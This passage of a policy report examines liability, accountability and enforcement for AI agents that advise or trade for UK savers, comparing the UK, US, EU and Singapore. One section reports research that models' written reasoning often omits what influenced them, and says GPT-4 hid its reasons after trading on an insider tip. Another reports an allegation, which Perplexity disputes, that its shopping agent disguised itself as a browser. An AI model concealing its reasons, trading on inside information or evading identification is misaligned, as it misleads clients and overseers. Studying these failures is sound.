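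American clients have no equivalent ombudsman. Most US brokerage agreements send disputes to arbitration, usually run by FINRA. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces cash and securities missing from a failed broker, but doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in value.

### What suppliers exclude

A firm that compensates its client may want to recover the money from its AI supplier. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most such disputes. Suppliers' standard terms commonly exclude liability for lost profits and indirect losses, disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, and make the customer responsible for checking it. They also tend to cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees for the previous 12 months.

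A cap like this matters most when one fault affects many clients. Suppose an adviser pays £60,000 a year for an agent, and a faulty update makes it sell 50 clients' pension funds at a loss of £30,000 each. The adviser owes the clients £1.5m but can recover at most £60,000 from the supplier. The adviser could challenge the cap, because English law requires limits in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable. But a court may be unsympathetic to a financial firm that could have negotiated the terms or bought insurance.

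Suppliers have a fair argument for limiting their liability. A company that sells the same model to 10,000 businesses can't inspect how each one uses it, and unlimited liability might make it refuse financial customers. The adviser should at least negotiate a higher cap for faults that only the supplier can prevent, such as an update released without notice. It should also secure the right to see the supplier's records, since it may need them to defend itself against claims from its clients.

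### What a senior manager must show

The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their part of a financial firm. The firm sets out each executive's duties in a statement of responsibilities, and the FCA approves the appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can ban the manager or impose a fine, none of which goes to the client. To do either, it must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

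The regime requires a manager to take reasonable steps, not to prevent every bad trade. Suppose the manager responsible for the pension agent approved its tests, limited what it could sell, and read monthly reports on clients' complaints. If a fault that nobody could have expected then caused the £30,000 loss, he probably met that standard. He probably didn't if the June report showed 40 sales against clients' instructions and he let the agent continue until October.

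Mills thinks the regime works well when AI assists or recommends and a person decides. Oversight is harder when the person only approves what the AI has prepared. If the person only observes, "meaningful human control" is likely to be difficult to show. The manager can produce records of what approvers saw and refused, but when people only observed, nobody judged the individual sale, so he has to rely on evidence about the whole system, such as its limits, tests and monitoring. That evidence goes out of date if the model's behaviour drifts or the supplier changes the model, and he may have no way to inspect the model himself.

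None of the firms that responded to Mills wanted a different accountability model, but they wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from an industry group, made the same request for cases involving complex supply chains and unregulated technology companies. Mills adds that better testing tools and less opaque models could eventually make the evidence easier to produce.

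Blaming executives for systems they can't control might put good people off the job, but a manager who can't control an agent can still refuse to launch it or give it less autonomy. Mills also argues that personal accountability could restrain a firm in a technological race that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business. The greater danger seems to be that managers will escape blame too easily. If "reasonable steps" comes to mean having extensive written policies, a manager could pass the test without knowing how often his agent ignores its clients.

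### The records a claim needs

| Record | What it could settle about the £30,000 loss |
|---|---|
| The mandate in force | Whether she had forbidden the sale, and whether she later changed her mind |
| The data the agent saw | Whether her instruction and the correct price reached it |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether an update changed its behaviour, and who installed it |
| The reasons it gave | What it told her or a supervisor at the time |
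| The checks the order passed | Whether a hard limit should have blocked it |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the sale, and what that person could see |

Ordinary code should write these records as events happen, in a form the agent can't edit. The firm should keep them for at least six years, because a client in England can usually sue for breach of contract for that long. It should keep pension records longer, because a mistake may go unnoticed until retirement.

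Exact times also affect how much she can claim, because the law generally doesn't compensate losses that a client could reasonably have avoided. If the records show that she knew of the sale when buying back would have cost £160,000 but waited for no good reason, the firm could argue that it owes her £10,000 instead of £30,000.

Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Her agent's developer might have her instructions, a data company might have the prices, and the broker might have the order. The DRCF has warned that interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility", according to the law firm Wiggin. A shared reference number on every message and order would let an investigator link these records.

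The company a client is claiming against usually holds most of the records, so it shouldn't benefit from losing them. If an adviser can't produce the mandate that was in force on the day of the sale, the ombudsman should normally accept the client's account of it unless other evidence contradicts her.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so its explanation for a sale may not describe the process that led to it. If the logged reason for selling the fund is "to reduce risk as retirement approaches", that might indicate that the agent had the wrong retirement date. But the agent may instead have reacted to a frightening headline and produced that reason afterwards.

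*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose more. An agent can also hide its reasons deliberately, as GPT-4 did after trading on the insider tip.

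Replaying the decision is a better test of what caused it. An investigator could give the same model version the original data 100 times, then remove one item and repeat. If the agent sells in 62 runs with the client's instruction not to sell and in 64 without it, the instruction made little or no difference. If sales fall to 3 in 100 without the headline, the headline probably drove the decision. The test can't prove what happened on the day, but it shows what usually influences the agent, and a court should give it more weight than the agent's own account. Replaying is possible only if the firm kept the data and the supplier still has the old model.

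### Fault, strict liability and insurance

Under fault-based liability, the client must show that someone was careless. This rewards firms that test and supervise their agents properly, and doesn't hold developers liable for misuse they couldn't foresee. The UKJT considers English law flexible enough to handle AI on this basis. It also thinks professionals may be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have, so an adviser could one day be at fault for not running a standard AI check that would have stopped the sale.

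The drawback is the cost of proof, since an expert who can investigate a complex AI system might charge more than the £30,000 at stake. This is much less of a problem for clients of authorised firms, who can complain to the ombudsman, but users of general-purpose assistants would normally have to go to court.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products in the UK, but the UKJT concludes that the Act typically covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes extending strict liability to software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. It would also let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

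These changes probably wouldn't help the pension client, because the proposals would extend compensation to psychiatric harm and to lost or corrupted data, but not to purely financial loss. The current law also judges a product by its condition when supplied. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raised this as a problem for AI, since some faults emerge only later. The final report is due in late 2027, and the law would change only if Parliament then acted.

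A narrower kind of strict liability would suit financial agents better. A firm would have to pay whenever its agent broke a client's mandate, however careful the firm had been. The client would need to prove only what the mandate allowed and what the agent did. If one client in 10,000 had such a claim each year, and each payout was £30,000, the annual cost would be £3 per client. At one in 1,000 it would be £30, which is 0.6% of a £5,000 account, so firms might turn small savers away.

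This rule would also be lopsided, because a client whose agent wrongly sold just before a crash would keep the benefit. That seems acceptable, since the firm controls the agent and can enforce much of the mandate in code. Extending the rule to every unsuitable trade within the mandate would be a mistake, because suitability involves judgement and clients would be tempted to call any investment unsuitable once it had lost value.

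Both kinds of liability do little for clients if the firm can't pay. UK financial advisers must already hold professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims for negligent advice. An insurer can spread the cost of rare mistakes across many firms and charge careless ones more. But one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers have little history to base prices on. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. A rule requiring insurance would fail if nobody sold the cover, or if the policies excluded the losses that matter most.

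A firm can use its own capital to repay clients even if an insurer refuses to pay. If a firm with 100,000 clients had to be able to repay 1% of them £30,000 each, it would need £30m, or £300 per client. If that capital cost 8% a year, it would add £24 a year to the cost of serving each client. A large bank could afford this, but a start-up might not be able to, even if its agent was safer. Regulators could base the requirement on how much money an agent can move and how hard its actions are to reverse, so that a firm whose agent only switches savings accounts would need much less capital than one whose agent sells pensions.

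Without either, the compensation scheme pays eligible claims when a firm fails, and other authorised firms fund it through a levy, so careful firms end up paying for careless ones. Clients who use general-purpose assistants usually lack even that protection. They may come to want it. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) reports that in the survey for the review, protection if something goes wrong was the most important factor in whether people would adopt AI for their finances, at 32%. An assistant's maker could voluntarily guarantee, for example, a refund of up to £50,000 if the assistant makes a trade that the user's written limits forbid.

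## How can the safeguards be enforced?

The FCA can order an authorised firm to compensate its clients, but it generally can't order the maker of a general-purpose assistant to do so. Enforcement therefore depends first on which companies need authorisation, and then on how likely regulators are to catch a firm that breaks the rules and how much they make it pay.

### How an assistant stays outside the perimeter

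A company needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries on a listed activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business". Mills takes this to mean continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury decides which activities are listed, and the FCA can only recommend changes. The requirement applies whatever technology a company uses, so a robo-adviser needs authorisation just as a human advice firm does.

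Suppose the saver with £200,000 describes her finances to a general-purpose assistant and asks which of two funds to buy, and it names one. A human adviser who did this for a fee would be giving regulated advice. But the FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. The assistant's maker can argue that it sells a tool for writing, coding and many other tasks, and has never offered to advise anyone on investments.

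In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a lawyer who advises financial firms, argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. He tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice. The wording of the law partly supports him. If a company is not authorised, its advice on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated advice even if it isn't tailored to the client. Newspapers and information services are exempt if their main purpose is not investment advice, but it is unclear whether this exemption covers a private conversation about one person's savings.

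Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime in the UK, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A client can also usually get out of any resulting agreement, recover what she paid under it and claim compensation for her loss.

The regulatory perimeter comes under pressure earlier than most other rules. Mills sees this pressure starting as soon as AI makes personalised recommendations, even if a person still makes every decision. Referral fees and paid placement would add to it, because an assistant's maker would then earn money much as a broker does. Regulated firms also complain that they can't offer the personalised help that unregulated assistants give freely.

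### The FCA's statement of 24 November 2026

The FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). A business cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities require it. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move from giving information to acting. A company whose agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions must work out which of those activities need authorisation.

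One agent could easily need several permissions. The activities Albu lists from the statement are payment services, financial promotions, information services, credit broking and financial advice. An agent that gathers the saver's account data, recommends a fund, finds her a loan and pays her bills could be involved in at least four.

The FCA said it has powers to intervene when a company offers regulated services without authorisation, and that it will use them if necessary. It also planned an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, but had not set a date.

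The statement is clearest about agents that act, and much less clear about an assistant that recommends a fund and leaves the saver to buy it. The FCA acknowledged that the legal questions are harder when a model relies on personal context. Companies must therefore classify their own products, and they have a commercial reason to decide that they don't need authorisation.

The statement came out on the day Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK, as The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reported. Other regulators had already obtained some concessions. Meta revised Muse's terms of use after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), though the CMA didn't say which clauses changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Meta also agreed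 to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the ICO, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme should give the ICO early evidence of problems, but it covers personal data, not the quality of financial recommendations.

### The letter to ministers and the Mills plan

Eight days earlier, on 16 November, the same regulators (the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom) had raised their concerns in a letter to four ministers, including the Chancellor (DRCF, 2026). They wrote that some companies had talked to them early, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

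KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which relies on two published accounts of the letter, reports that companies must check before launch whether they need authorisation, and reassess the product when they change it. The regulators named fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations as risks to address. They also reminded banks and other financial firms that their duties to customers still apply when they make deals with agent providers. The letter created no new duties. It followed the regulators' joint statement in October that existing law covers personal agents.

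Mills had proposed a longer-term plan for the perimeter in July:

1. Within three to six months, review how people use general-purpose assistants for money decisions and whether the current rules fit.
2. Keep monitoring how far people rely on AI, what harm it does and how its makers earn money.
3. Talk to AI companies early, to reduce the need for disruptive intervention later.
4. Prepare measures that target particular activities without requiring full authorisation, and set evidence-based thresholds for using them.
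5. Cooperate more closely with other regulators, and in the long run ask the government for new powers.

On this timetable, the review should finish by January 2027. The fourth step could use the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury have an activity regulated without requiring everyone who does it to become an authorised firm. For example, the FCA could require any service that places trades for UK consumers to enforce a spending limit and keep records, without regulating an assistant that explains what a bond is. This seems more suitable than making every AI company meet the standards for a wealth manager.

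The new powers would include direct use of the consumer law that the CMA enforces. The CMA can fine any company, financial or not, up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law, which would matter even to Google or Meta.

Industry groups mostly welcomed the plan, and the wealth managers' association PIMFA wants a level playing field for regulated firms. The lawyer Jonathan Herbst says in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that Mills is "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech". That restraint was reasonable in July, when Mills had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. It will be harder to defend if agents like Muse start moving savings.

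### Four jurisdictions compared

The UK, the United States, the EU and Singapore all license companies that advise on investments, and differ mainly in what they have added for AI.

| Place | Main rules on advice and trading | What it has added for AI | Effect on a general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Authorisation, suitability, Consumer Duty | Guidance and examples | Outside, in the FCA's view, if it only answers questions |
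| United States | Adviser and broker law | No SEC rule specific to AI advice | Unclear |
| EU | MiFID II, the law on investment services | The AI Act, which doesn't class investment advice as high-risk | Covered by the AI Act's general rules |
| Singapore | Licences for financial advisers | Proposed guidelines on AI risk | Outside the guidelines, which are for financial institutions |

In the United States, a company is an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal advice don't have to register. An assistant that tailors its answers to each user doesn't fit that exemption well, but its maker can argue that subscribers pay for a general tool rather than advice about securities. Brokers have a separate duty to act in a retail customer's best interest when they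 make a recommendation. If a customer's own agent picks the shares, the broker may not have made one, so this duty may not apply.

The SEC withdrew its rule on predictive technology in 2025 and has not replaced it, relying instead on existing duties and examinations. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that in June 2026, Democrats on a House committee asked the SEC's chairman to explain the agency's view of agents that trade and advise. The SEC's director of investment management has told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for professionals, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Examiners are reportedly asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI (InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026)).

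The SEC also created a post for AI and examinations in July. In *By creating a new AI and exams position*, Nicodemus (2026) suggests that this could mean tougher enforcement of the rule against misleading adverts by advisers. That would help against exaggerated claims about AI, but less against poor trades by an agent whose abilities were not exaggerated.

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties on testing, records and human oversight for a list of high-risk uses. The duties for these uses don't apply yet, and the list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. The omission could be justified where investors can ignore bad advice, an option borrowers don't have with a credit score, but not where an agent trades without asking.

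The main EU law is therefore MiFID II, which requires firms to be authorised and their advice to be suitable, much as UK law does. In May 2024, the EU's markets authority, ESMA, explained how MiFID II applies to AI and said that a firm's management is responsible even if employees use a tool such as ChatGPT without management's knowledge. One part of the AI Act does apply directly to general-purpose assistants. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. This ban might cover an assistant that pressed payday loans on someone in financial distress, but it would not cover an honest recommendation of a poor fund.

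The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover AI agents as well as simpler systems, and took comments until January 2026. Firms would list everything they use AI for, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and match the controls to the rating. The authority planned to give firms 12 months to comply after publishing the final version. The guidelines would not be binding law, but the authority can take a firm's compliance into account when it assesses the firm's risk.

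### The record against automated advisers

The SEC has brought cases against robo-advisers since 2018, and these cases are the best evidence of how existing law applies to automated advice. The table draws on the SEC's announcements of five settlements, in which the firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

| Firm | What the SEC found | Period | Settled | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | It said it watched for trades that would cancel clients' tax savings, but it didn't | 2012–2016 | December 2018 | $250,000 |
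| Hedgeable | It advertised returns based on less than 4% of its clients' accounts | 2016–2017 | December 2018 | $80,000 |
| Betterment | It misdescribed its tax service, which also had coding errors | 2016–2019 | April 2023 | $9m |
| Delphia | It claimed that its AI used clients' data to pick investments, but it didn't | 2019–2023 | March 2024 | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It falsely claimed to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | 2023 | March 2024 | $175,000 |

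Wealthfront and Betterment offered tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells investments that have fallen and uses the losses to cut the client's tax bill. In the US, clients can't use a loss straight away if they buy the same investment within 30 days. Such purchases occurred in at least 31% of the Wealthfront accounts that used the service. Betterment checked accounts less often than it had led clients to believe, and two coding errors stopped its software from harvesting some losses. In total, more than 25,000 Betterment accounts lost about $4m in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each.

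Almost no client would sue over $160, which is a strong reason not to rely on private claims alone.

The SEC was slow in most of these cases. Betterment settled about seven years after the problems began, and Wealthfront about six. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in this way, according to the SEC's order, but it kept making the claim in some of its marketing until 2023. The Global Predictions case took about a year, probably because anyone could read the false claim on the firm's website.

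Later cases have been similar. In October 2024, two people behind the investment firm Rimar Capital agreed to pay penalties of $310,000 over false claims that it used AI to trade. They had helped to raise nearly $4m from 45 investors.

The SEC built all of these cases largely on misleading statements, as it did with Schwab. Comparing a firm's promise with what its software did is much easier than proving that a portfolio was unsuitable. A firm that makes only vague promises is therefore harder to catch. Another advantage of a written mandate is that it gives the regulator specific promises to check. None of the cases involved an agent that chose trades for itself, so they don't show how the SEC would handle one.

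### When does a penalty deter?

A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if p × S > G, where p is the chance of detection, S is the total sanction and G is what the firm would gain by breaking the rule.

Schwab's settlement is a good test of deterrence because the SEC published an estimate of the gain. The total sanction was $186.5m, including a $135m penalty. If the interest Schwab paid roughly equals what the use of the money was worth, its total gain was $51.5m. The sanction would deter a firm in the same position only if the firm expected at least a 28% chance of detection (51.5 ÷ 186.5).

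That condition is fairly hard to meet. Suppose examiners visit 12% of firms each year and would spot a conflict like this in half of their visits. A firm that kept such a conflict going for four years would have only about a 22% chance of being caught, so breaking the rule would still be profitable on average. Without the $135m penalty, it would be profitable at any chance of detection below 100%, because a firm that was caught would only have to return its gains.

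The calculation leaves out the damage to a firm's reputation, which could cost more than the fine. It also leaves out delay, which weakens deterrence. An executive who earns a bonus this year may have left by the time the regulator acts, so penalties on individuals matter as well as penalties on firms.

Betterment's $9m penalty was more than twice what its clients lost. Wealthfront's $250,000 penalty looks much weaker. The firm managed over $11 billion and charged 0.25% a year, which would bring in up to about $27m annually, so the penalty was three or four days' revenue. Neither firm's gain is public, and a firm that fails to check its software may gain only the money it saves by skipping the checks.

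Skipping tests to save money is probably the most common temptation for firms that run AI agents. If a firm can save £500,000 this way and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine must exceed £5m to deter it. A start-up with £1m in the bank can't pay that, so a larger fine won't change its incentives. For such firms, regulators have to rely more on checks before launch, such as authorisation and capital requirements.

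### Stopping agents at the broker

A regulator can't watch every agent, but an agent has to go through a broker to buy shares on an exchange. If brokers turned away agents they couldn't identify, a developer would have a reason to follow the rules even if no regulator ever examined it. According to Albu, the FCA has moved slightly in this direction by asking firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by AI agents.

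Companies outside finance have tried several policies on AI agents. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines bans transactions by unauthorised bots. Brokers could follow any of these examples, but they have more to lose if an impostor gets in.

Enforcement is difficult because an agent that doesn't identify itself is hard to recognise. An agent that controls the client's browser uses her password and clicks the same buttons she would. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed the allegation.

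Blocking suspected agents automatically could also do a lot of harm. Suppose a broker has a million logins a day and hidden agents account for 1% of them. If its software catches 90% of the agent logins and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it blocks 9,000 logins by agents and 9,900 by people. It would be better to let a flagged user look at the account but ask for a fingerprint or a phone call before any trade.

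Brokers could also abuse this power. A broker that earns money from clients' idle cash might call an agent unsafe and reject it because it would move the cash elsewhere. UK open banking already has a solution. Only companies that the FCA has authorised or registered can connect to a customer's payment account. A bank can refuse one of them only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the FCA.

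A register of agent operators could work in the same way for investments. Each operator would give its legal name, a contact who can stop the agent at any hour, and a digital certificate that brokers can check. Registration is much cheaper than authorisation, so small developers could afford it. But clients might mistake registration for approval, so the register should state plainly that the FCA has not tested the listed agents.

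### Incident reports

UK authorised firms must already tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to know, which should include an agent that breaks clients' mandates. The makers of general-purpose assistants have no equivalent duty to the FCA. This matters because a fault can look minor to each firm that sees it. If one model update leads to 20 wrong sales at each of five brokerages, each brokerage may think its 20 are not worth reporting, but a regulator with all five reports would see 100 wrong sales and a common cause.

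Firms won't always report errors voluntarily, even if the regulator promises not to fine those that do. Suppose a firm discovers that its agent has accidentally overcharged clients by £1m. If it reports the error, it repays £1m. If it hides the error and the regulator finds out, it must pay £3m in all. With a 20% chance of detection, hiding the error costs an average of £600,000, which is £400,000 less than reporting it. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the total the firm must pay when caught exceeds £5m or the chance of detection exceeds one in three.

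A good reporting rule would also use a trigger that software can detect, such as any trade outside a client's mandate, and let firms report minor cases in a monthly file. If the rule covered only "serious" incidents, firms would have to judge whether their own mistakes were serious.

### Regulators' own AI

The FCA wants to use AI to improve its chance of catching problems. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, it plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision, analyses firms' activities and intervenes sooner. Mills recommends this because it would make the FCA more efficient, let it prevent more harm and help it keep up with the firms it supervises. People would still decide when to intervene, and the FCA would have to meet the same standards of explanation and oversight that it expects of firms.

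This could make deterrence much stronger. A sanction must exceed £10m to outweigh a £1m gain if the chance of detection is 10%, but only £2.5m if the chance is 40%. AI could also shorten the delays. A program that compared each firm's promises with its trading records every month might have detected Wealthfront's missing checks within weeks.

The FCA would need far better data to do this. Mills stresses that it depends on timely, structured records from firms, and a regulator that receives only summaries can't check individual trades against mandates. Firms might also learn what triggers an alert and stay just below the threshold, so the FCA should still examine some firms at random. Better software won't help the FCA supervise companies outside its regulatory perimeter unless they share their records voluntarily or a new law requires them to.

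### New rules or existing duties?

The best argument for relying on existing duties is that they have worked for new technology before. The SEC brought its robo-adviser cases under a law from 1940. Mills concludes that the UK framework remains sound. Detailed AI rules can also go out of date within months, or be far too broad, as critics said of the SEC's abandoned proposal.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in October that AI was moving faster than any regulatory framework was designed to move, but that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit". She wants to make the existing boundary clear, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026).

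The case for new rules is strongest where nobody currently has a duty. Clarifying the regulatory boundary doesn't help a saver whose assistant is clearly outside it. Existing rules also don't require agents to identify themselves to brokers, or require an assistant's maker to report financial harm, and guidance can't create those obligations.

Regulators could extend the perimeter too far. If AI companies needed full authorisation to answer any question about investments, many would probably program their assistants to refuse, and savers could lose a free and mostly sensible source of help. This objection is much weaker for an agent that places trades.

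The most sensible course is probably to use existing duties for authorised firms and add a few narrow rules for anyone else whose agent trades or moves money. These rules could cover identification, enforceable limits, records and incident reports. Before that, the FCA should publish worked examples of when an assistant's recommendation becomes regulated advice. If Fatchett is right, some assistants may already need authorisation, and the gap is in enforcement rather than the law.

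### Agents beyond the reach of either

Suppose the saver downloads a free AI model, runs it on her laptop and writes a short program that connects it to her brokerage account. She is managing her own money, so she doesn't need authorisation, and no company is providing her a service. The model's developer may not know she exists. Nobody has a duty to test the agent, and a ban on such programs would be almost impossible to enforce.

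Her broker can still partly protect her with hard limits. If she trades cryptocurrency from a wallet on her own computer, she may not have a broker. A regulator can then only warn her, or set rules for the exchanges where she turns pounds into cryptocurrency and back.

Agents sold from abroad are a more serious problem, because a company is profiting from them. UK law restricts the promotion of investments to people in the UK even if the seller is overseas. But the FCA may be unable to collect a fine or obtain records from a company with no staff or assets in the country. The FCA published more than 2,000 warnings about unauthorised firms and individuals in 2024, although an operator can respond to a warning by changing its name.

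The FCA has a better chance if it targets the businesses the operator depends on. An app store can remove the agent, a search engine can reject its adverts, and banks and card networks can stop taking payments for it. These companies have offices in the UK and reputations to protect. None of this recovers money that a client has already sent abroad.
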